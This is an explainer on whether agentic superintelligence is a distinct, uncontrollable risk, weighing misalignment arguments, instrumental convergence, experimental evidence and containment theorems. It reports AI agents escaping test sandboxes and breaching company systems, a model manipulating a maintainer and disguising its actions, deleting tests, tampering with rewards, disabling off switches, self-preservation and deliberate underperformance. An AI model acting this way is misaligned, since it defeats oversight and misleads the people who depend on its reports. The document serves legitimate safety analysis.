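# Agentic superintelligence as a distinct risk, and the comparison with human hackers

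## What is the disagreement about?

Agentic superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that would clearly outperform the best people at almost all cognitive tasks and would act in the world to pursue goals, rather than only answer questions. Some researchers argue that nobody could control such a system and that nobody should build it. Critics reply that the world already faces hostile people of widely varying skill, from teenagers with borrowed tools to state hacking teams, and copes with them largely by limiting what they can access. They would treat a very capable AI system as another intruder and limit its access in the same way.

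Both sides of the dispute can cite a real case from 2026. Between May and July of that year, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past the network restrictions around them and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the episode. The default one, which critics of the superintelligence argument can cite, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one, which proponents can cite, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of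 their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

### From answering to acting

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

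If an online shop's checkout page sometimes charges customers twice, a programmer can paste the faulty code into a question-answering model, which returns a corrected version. She reads it and tries it, and it goes live only if she decides to publish it.

With a single tool, a command that runs the shop's automatic tests on a private copy of the code, the model can propose a correction, run the tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps thirty times in a morning. No person takes part in this loop, but it affects only the private copy.

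A long-running agent gets an instruction ("stop the double charges") and access to the code, the server logs and the system that publishes changes to the live site. It may work for hours or days. It reads the logs, traces the fault to a component that another team maintains, rewrites that component and publishes the result. The programmer didn't specify any of these steps, and she might have objected to some of them.

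Agents of this last sort are in use, and the range of tasks they can do is growing quickly. Frontier models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They are weaker at work that calls for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

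Behaviour is goal-directed when it adjusts to changing circumstances to reach an outcome, as a navigation program does when it finds another route around a closed road. This does not imply that the program wants anything. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex activities there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. An argument about what a superintelligence would do to achieve its goals therefore does not need to settle whether it is conscious.

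### Misalignment and loss of control

Suppose the shop's agent learned during training that it earns a reward when tests pass. If it can't get a test to pass, it might delete the test. The remaining tests would all pass, but the shop would still charge people twice. This is a small case of misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intended. Misuse is a different problem, in which an AI system follows the orders of a person who wants to do harm, such as a thief who tells an agent to empty someone's bank account.

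Or suppose the agent needs a database password that nobody supplied, finds one in an old file and uses it. Getting the password has become an instrumental goal, which Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, defines as a goal that nobody programmed but that is useful for reaching the system's programmed goals. As anecdotal evidence, he cites a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

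Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer predict, correct or stop an AI system's behaviour. Published definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that escapes from a test and runs loose for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the panel's definition but would fall well short of the report's. People who agree on all the facts of such a case can therefore still disagree about whether control was lost.

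### What "superintelligence" adds

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes advanced AI by three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Many machines have one or two of these. A chess program is extremely competent at one task, and a chatbot is general but waits for a person's input at every turn. Aguirre worries about systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, a combination that only people had when he wrote.

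Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for a more advanced system, one that outperforms even collective human expertise. At minimum, he asks readers to picture many AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. This is a stricter standard than beating the best individual at almost every task. A system slightly better than the best lone hacker could still lose to the combined staff of an intelligence agency, but one that met Aguirre's description could not, more or less by definition, unless something other than ability held it back.

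Whether anything else could hold it back is a question that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make easier to ask. Their typology of agency has four dimensions. Autonomy and generality are close to Aguirre's. Goal complexity measures how far a system can break a hard objective into smaller ones and then balance and sequence them. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment, and it depends partly on how much a system can control in its environment and partly on how consequential that environment is for people. They scored four systems from 0 to 5:

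| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old by the standards of late 2026, but the pattern is still instructive. AlphaGo mastered Go but scores 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect only a simulated board. The two language models have the same generality, but the one with tools scores higher on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that a single underlying model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools.

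Much of the disagreement is about efficacy, which Aguirre's list leaves out. Critics of the superintelligence argument treat a system's efficacy as set from outside, by people deciding what the system is allowed to act on. Proponents doubt that those limits would hold once the system's other abilities had grown far enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note a concern among safety researchers that highly capable agents could escape or get around attempts to confine them to a virtual world.

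### Fences and intruders

Software engineers have several standard ways to limit what a program can access. One is an application programming interface, or API, the fixed set of requests through which one program may use another. The shop's payment provider might accept only requests to charge a card, refund a charge or look up a charge, and return an error message for anything else. A channel that permits only a few well-defined actions is called a narrow interface. The permitted actions can still cause harm. For example, an agent that may issue refunds could refund every customer the shop has ever had.

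A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The private copy of the shop's code was a simple sandbox. An agent can wreck that copy without any customer noticing, as long as the sandbox contains the agent.

Least privilege is the security rule that a program or person gets only the access its task needs. An agent repairing a checkout page, for example, doesn't need access to payroll. Casper and Mindermann list the rule first among ten principles for managing agents, and they cite the Chinese provider Huawei Cloud on the risk of ignoring it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run directly on a person's machine with all of that person's permissions, so an attacker who compromises the agent gains control of the whole machine. Huawei Cloud warns customers against granting permissions with a single click to save time. Wide access is more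 convenient, though, because the agent needs less setup and asks fewer questions.

The people who attack such systems vary widely in skill. A script kiddie has little and runs tools that others wrote. An expert hacker, working alone or in a criminal or state team, can find new flaws and build new tools. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that the seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but such attacks did require real skill at the time. Script kiddies needed far less, and the number of potential attackers rose as ready-made tools spread. Schneier says that computers have separated ability from skill, and that AI is now widening the gap faster. A beginner with a capable agent can do things that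 only an expert could do before, without learning how or absorbing the professional norms that usually come with the learning.

### Two positions

Aguirre argues that a superhuman general-purpose system would be "inherently uncontrollable", since people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. He expects that its goals and capabilities would exceed those of humans, and that people would hand it power or it would take power itself. He thinks containment measures would do little to prevent this, because the people designing them would be less capable than the system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a milder doubt, leaving open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, whereas Aguirre thinks it would happen by default and wants governments to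 prevent anyone from building a superhuman general-purpose system.

The opposing position is that power, the ability to change the world, depends on access, resources and other people as well as on capability. An AI agent runs on somebody's computers and needs credentials, money or human help to get much done. Security professionals have long experience denying these things to clever enemies. In 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (an English-speaking intelligence alliance) warned about AI models that hack autonomously, and Schneier observes that nearly all their advice was decades old, only more urgent. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

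Neither man was talking about superintelligence. Schneier was talking about people who use AI tools, and he expects them to do serious damage. Their remarks support the modest claim that ordinary defences still help a good deal against present systems. Aguirre rejects extending that claim to a system more capable than every defender.

### Three claims

The argument is hard to follow partly because people treat three independent claims as one: that an agentic superintelligence would be dangerous, that the danger would be of a new kind, and that nobody should build it.

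A danger can be severe even if it is familiar. *Set Sail For Fail?*, Nintil's essay on AI risk, argues that an AI system could pose risks even if it could manipulate people no better than the most skilled con artist and could improve itself only somewhat. The essay assumes that the system has an explicitly harmful goal and no restraints, so it addresses how much damage a capable system could do, but not how likely that damage is.

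A superintelligence could also be new without being harmful. Aguirre allows that it might treat people well, but he objects that it would then control the future. A world in which nobody could correct the most capable actor would be unlike any before it, even if everyone lived comfortably.

A person can oppose building agentic superintelligence without believing that it poses a distinct risk. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) object above all to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Because their objection is to autonomy, it would also apply to a system well short of superintelligence. A person might also accept that the danger is both grave and new and still want to build the system, because the benefits look large enough or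 because a rival would otherwise build it first.

The comparison with human hackers is most relevant to whether the danger is new. If the defences that work against expert teams would also work against a superintelligence, the danger is a stronger form of an existing one. That would not show that building the system is wise, since governments restrict many familiar dangers, including nuclear weapons.

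## Why do some researchers say it should not be built?

The case against building agentic superintelligence is a chain of claims, and a reader can doubt any one of them without doubting the rest. Most of it comes from two works. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises that end with humanity permanently losing power to AI systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explained how present training methods could lead there and what developers should do about it. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

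1. Companies will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power and that plan with an accurate picture of the world, and they will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Present training methods can leave such a system with goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays in operation, keeps its options open and gains resources, so the system would tend to seek these things even when people object.
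4. A system with superhuman abilities could succeed.
5. People could not reverse the result.
6. When a possible harm is extreme and nobody can estimate its likelihood, people should not run the risk until they know how to avoid it.

Therefore nobody should build an agentic superintelligence until somebody knows how to make one safe.

Carlsmith defends versions of the first five claims but doesn't address policy. The sixth comes from Bengio and colleagues and makes their conclusion conditional. They want developers not to build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design.

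### Will anyone build such a system?

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough for it to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A system with all three properties could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans.

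An agentic superintelligence would have all three properties. Carlsmith's threshold is lower, since a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion could meet it even if it were mediocre at much else.

Useful AI might not need to plan like this. Carlsmith himself points out that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of fixed responses (if it is in the hallway, it moves north). It could tidy a house reliably but would have no drive to improve itself or look for stranger ways to tidy. Grace expects customers to avoid stronger agents if they tend to cause damage, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules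 predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

One of Grace's scenarios has dated. It described an economy in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, but long-running agents are now in use too. In another scenario, agents plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable but behave like a person doing that job, without taking every conceivable opportunity to raise profits. Nothing in the present market rules this out. Companies have strong reasons to build agents that plan, but it is less clear that they have reasons to build relentless ones, and the rest of the argument depends on agents being fairly relentless.

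### How training produces unintended goals

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals into them line by line. The systems first learn to imitate human text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which uses a score, called the reward, to make the behaviour that earned it more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways this training can go wrong.

The reward may measure the wrong thing, a failure known as goal misspecification. An AI system with the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could get a perfect score by eliminating all life. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal if some other goal would have earned the same score throughout training, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was usually at the end of the level.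 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

A third worry is reward tampering, in which the system takes control of its own reward. Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear cub by giving it fish for good behaviour. The method works until the grown bear realises that it can take the fish. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable agent may be able to reach that computer. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, an agent gets the highest long-run reward by taking control of the reward mechanism and setting the reward to its maximum. An agent that planned to do this would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Training a system to imitate human text is also risky, because the text contains many examples of people deceiving others and protecting themselves.

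Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training will produce some misalignment but denies that this does much to support the argument for catastrophe. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity. He finds no example of training going wrong on anything like that scale, and many of the standard examples involve very simple systems. He also considers a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, now an old model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

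Grace also argues that because people's values differ, each person must be able to tolerate living under a range of values close to their own, and an AI system's values would only have to fall within that range. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because if a description of what people want leaves out boredom, the best possible future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace answers that leaving out the nose would also ruin a drawing of a face, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do so. If AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it might well carry them out better than she does.

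Both replies assume that a system which has learned what people value will act on those values. Grace herself notes that a system might instead understand its situation and imitate the intended values until it was free to pursue others, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for a milder version of this problem. In training, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both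 copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a coding task.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to favour the grader over users or developers also trended upward during the run, while preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

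This undercuts Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, because a model that had learned to give whatever answer a grader rewards would also refuse to infect everyone with tumours. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment evaluations may fail to distinguish an aligned model from a reward-seeking one, and that further training may only teach the reward-seeking model more about what graders like. But the experiment does not show misalignment on anything near the scale Thorstad asks for. The models had skipped safety training, and the researchers had planted the models' beliefs. The late version's 87% was also close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change was that it became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce a goal nobody intended, but only weak evidence of how bad such goals can get.

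### Why a trivial goal favours staying switched on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch someone a coffee. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the moral of this example from Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

A robot sent to fetch coffee scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The robot could first disable its off switch, which removes that danger but has a 5% chance of spoiling the errand, perhaps because the café closes in the meantime. Its expected score is 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables it. A robot that cares only about coffee will therefore disable the switch, and in general it will do so whenever *p*, the chance of being switched off, is greater than *c*, the chance that interfering ruins the task. The same condition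 applies to a robot sent for tea, and neither robot has to fear death to disable its switch.

If the robot has some respect for people, it counts disabling the switch as a loss of *d*. Interfering is then worthwhile only if *p* − *c* is greater than *d*, so with these numbers any *d* above 0.15 protects the switch. But if the job is to deliver a million coffees, a single shutdown would end it, and the millionth coffee counts for as much as the first, then interfering gains the robot 150,000 coffees on average, and even a *d* of 1,000 is too small to protect the switch. Thorstad calls the catastrophic version of this rapid swamping, in which an achievable amount of success at some goal outweighs, for the agent, the harm of disempowering humanity. This result depends largely on the goal having no natural end. Grace observes that an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy, or concerns only the near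 future, need not take an interest in controlling everything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version of the general claim, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with any of a wide range of final goals would likely pursue the same instrumental goals: preserving themselves and their final goals, improving their own abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources.

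### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Thorstad's main criticism is that people treat three claims as one: that power would be useful for most goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

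Gallow illustrates the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* with a billion dollars, which would help him a great deal but which he does not intend to pursue. Whether it is rational to seek something depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An agent whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. He is right about *d* in the coffee example, which depends entirely on what the robot cares about. He is less convincing about *c*, because a more capable robot is less likely to botch the job whatever it wants.

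Researchers have tried to prove the claim mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Turner and colleagues (2021), rests on counting. In a much simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its preferences, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, so it stays on in three cases out of four. The actual theorem compares how many ways of shuffling rewards among states favour each choice. If the options one choice opens up include a relabelled copy of those another opens up, then at least as many shufflings favour the first choice as the second.

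Thorstad's counterexample, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Building such a network would then be an easy fix for the danger. But if that conclusion is absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all these states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that the shufflings have little to do with how an agent gets its values. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having many bad options does not make his kindness a matter of luck.

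For the sake of argument, Gallow assumes that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what would follow from rationality alone. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The biases he does find make an option more likely than some of its alternatives, but not necessarily more likely than not. They can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, he noted that more of an agent's possible plans begin with a step that opens up options, which favours power-seeking, but that such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

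The critics disagree on some points. Gallow confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The coffee example also assumes that promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments depend on some account of what promoting a goal means, and that philosophers have rival accounts.

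By contrast, *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. On this view, the agent has an incentive to reduce that ability, regardless of how likely various goals are. The paper concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Tarsney's defence is more useful here. He models an agent with randomly generated goals moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but is often little help in predicting what an agent will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot tell which option gives it more power, since one agent might do better with money and another with a laboratory. This difficulty shrinks as an agent comes within reach of absolute or near-absolute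 power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers.

So the argument is weak for an agent choosing between slightly more money and slightly more access, and stronger for one that could take nearly everything. That is some reason to expect a superintelligence to behave differently from current agents, but it doesn't show that it would ignore people's interests. An agent that cared enough about people would leave them in charge even if it could take over, so the argument still depends mostly on whether training makes an agent care that much.

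### Could it succeed?

Bengio and colleagues compare a superintelligence escaping control to a superhuman chess program beating you. You can't foresee its moves, although you know you will lose. They don't try to predict how the escape would happen, but they list abilities that would help. An agent good at hacking could copy itself to many computers, making it harder to switch off, and could steal cryptocurrency to pay people for work it couldn't do itself. One good at persuasion might influence the head of a government or company, and through that person everyone below them. Even inside a sandbox, an agent can affect the world through the people who read its output.

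According to a popular argument by analogy, the fate of chimpanzees lies in human hands because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not deliberately shape human evolution, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

The larger objection is that a superintelligent agent might lack the access it needs to act on its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still unable to affect the world. They answer that internet access alone makes a great deal possible, given what human hackers have done with it and that the leader of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. This argument makes it look possible for an agent with a network connection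 to escape control, and much less obviously possible for one without, but it does not prove that control must fail.

People might also have friendly superintelligences to defend them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks are much faster than the defence against them. A hostile system could prepare a contagious virus in secret. A friendly one might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime. This argument is somewhat persuasive, although it assumes that the hostile system has access to a laboratory or to people willing to work in one.

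### Could people undo it?

A power-seeking AI agent would actively work against the people trying to stop it, and Carlsmith regards this as the main reason a failure could grow to an existential scale. Most accidents don't resist being cleaned up. Nuclear contamination, his example, is hard to contain but is not trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are more like a power-seeking agent because they replicate, but they can't plan. An AI system that merely malfunctioned could do a lot of harm, but people would have a good chance of noticing and correcting it.

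Smaller failures might come first, and people might learn from them. Carlsmith allows for this by separating two premises. The first is that AI systems will seek power in ways that collectively cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The second is that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. A reader can accept the first premise and still think that people would step in before the problem grew that large.

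Bengio and colleagues respond that a capable agent with its own goals would behave well until it was confident of winning, so the small failures might never appear. But their account also suggests that an agent that knew a new version was about to replace it might act before it was sure of success. Its bad behaviour would then come to light while people could still deal with it. Whether there would be warnings depends on how patient such systems are and how often developers replace them, which they currently do often.

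People and AI systems could also strike a bargain, since each could have something to offer the other. Bengio and colleagues think such deals last only while neither side is sure of winning a conflict. They expect a self-preserving agent to keep its side of the deal until it no longer needs to.

### How strong is the experimental evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how well experiments support these concerns. Three of its six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, so they had no obvious motive to play the danger down. The paper covers 19 influential studies from 2024 and 2025 and examines what each showed about eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important. Some studies were relevant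 to more than one property, which made 25 pairings of a study with a property.

Three authors independently scored each pairing for three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, such as real deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a finding speculative. If most scores were "proceed with caution", the finding was weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed. If most were "reasonable", it was highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then worked out what stricter and more generous scorers might have concluded.

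| Property | Findings for / against | Judgement | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
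| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

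Overall, they found loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They did not combine the eight judgements into one score, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) threatened 16 models with shutdown and found self-preserving behaviour. But the scenarios left a harmful act as the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving instead. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models which had learned to exploit easy flaws sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of cases and after an artificial course of training, but further training did not eliminate it. Most of the deception studies strongly steered the model towards deceiving.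 Uuk and colleagues also cite Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compare such research to the ape language research of the 1970s, as a caution against reading human strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may never change for the most dangerous properties, because it would be irresponsible to run a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and spread. Such weak evidence offers little reassurance. However, they chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so their sample probably over-represents alarming results.

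They warn that the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which by December 2026 leaves out well over a year of rapid progress. Its judgement against situational awareness is the most likely to be out of date. That judgement rested heavily on a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed tests of situational awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions from the o3 line reasoned openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted worse work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are also test results, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models don't know when they are being tested.

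### From a risk to a refusal

Someone could doubt several of these steps and still oppose building the system. In 2021, Carlsmith gave about a 65% chance that systems with his three properties would be feasible by 2070, and about a 5% chance that all six of his premises would hold by then. This means he gave the other five premises together only about an 8% chance of holding if such systems were feasible. In 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He stresses that these are rough personal estimates, but even a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment would be far more than people accept from any other technology. Bengio and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where safety rules aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours.

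These researchers appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should avoid an action when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. Critics usually object that the principle leaves out the benefits lost by holding back, which for AI might include cures for diseases. Bengio and colleagues believe that AI without agency, such as the "Scientist AI" they propose, could provide many of the same benefits. If they are right, much less would be lost by waiting.

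Thorstad thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who warn of existential risk from AI. Governments and donors already devote a great deal of attention and money to this risk, which he thinks calls for a correspondingly strong argument, especially when poverty and global health compete for the same resources. Uuk and colleagues take a middle position. They say weak evidence of an irreversible harm is a reason to invest in better tests and monitoring, and they recommend neither dismissal nor short-term alarm. Bengio and colleagues would answer that better tests do not help much if there is no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

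## Has anyone proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

The arguments against building agentic superintelligence mostly concern what is likely. A few researchers go further and argue that controlling one is mathematically impossible. Their best-known result comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which the employer of two of its authors publicised under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is correct but much narrower than the headline. It proves that no checker can always be right about every possible program, but people control many things without such a checker.

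### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from one to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Other programs are much harder to classify. Suppose a program tests the even numbers above 2 one by one and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To predict whether it will stop, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which was posed in 1742 and is still unproven.

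The halting problem is to find a single method that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose one did, and call it a halting-checker. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the checker predicts that it would stop, the contrary program runs for ever; otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

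### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to show that a perfect harm-checker is impossible too:

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program P whose halting behaviour you want to know. P runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
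3. Write a new program that runs P to the end and then does something harmful.
4. If P stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If P runs for ever, the new program never gets that far. It is therefore harmful exactly when P stops.
5. Give the new program to the harm-checker. The verdict reveals whether P stops.
6. This works for every P, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

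None of these steps is specific to AI. To extend them to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They call such a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no method can predict harm correctly in every case, they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

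The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected to this second stage in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A person with pencil, paper and a rubber can also carry out any program, as Turing remarked, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. They carry out the procedures that suit their purposes. An AI system could likewise surpass people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs, and its designers could build it not to run them. That looks harder now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run new code. The Centre also points out that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Ordinary engineers are therefore unlikely to write one by accident, but a system trying to get past a checker might do so on purpose.

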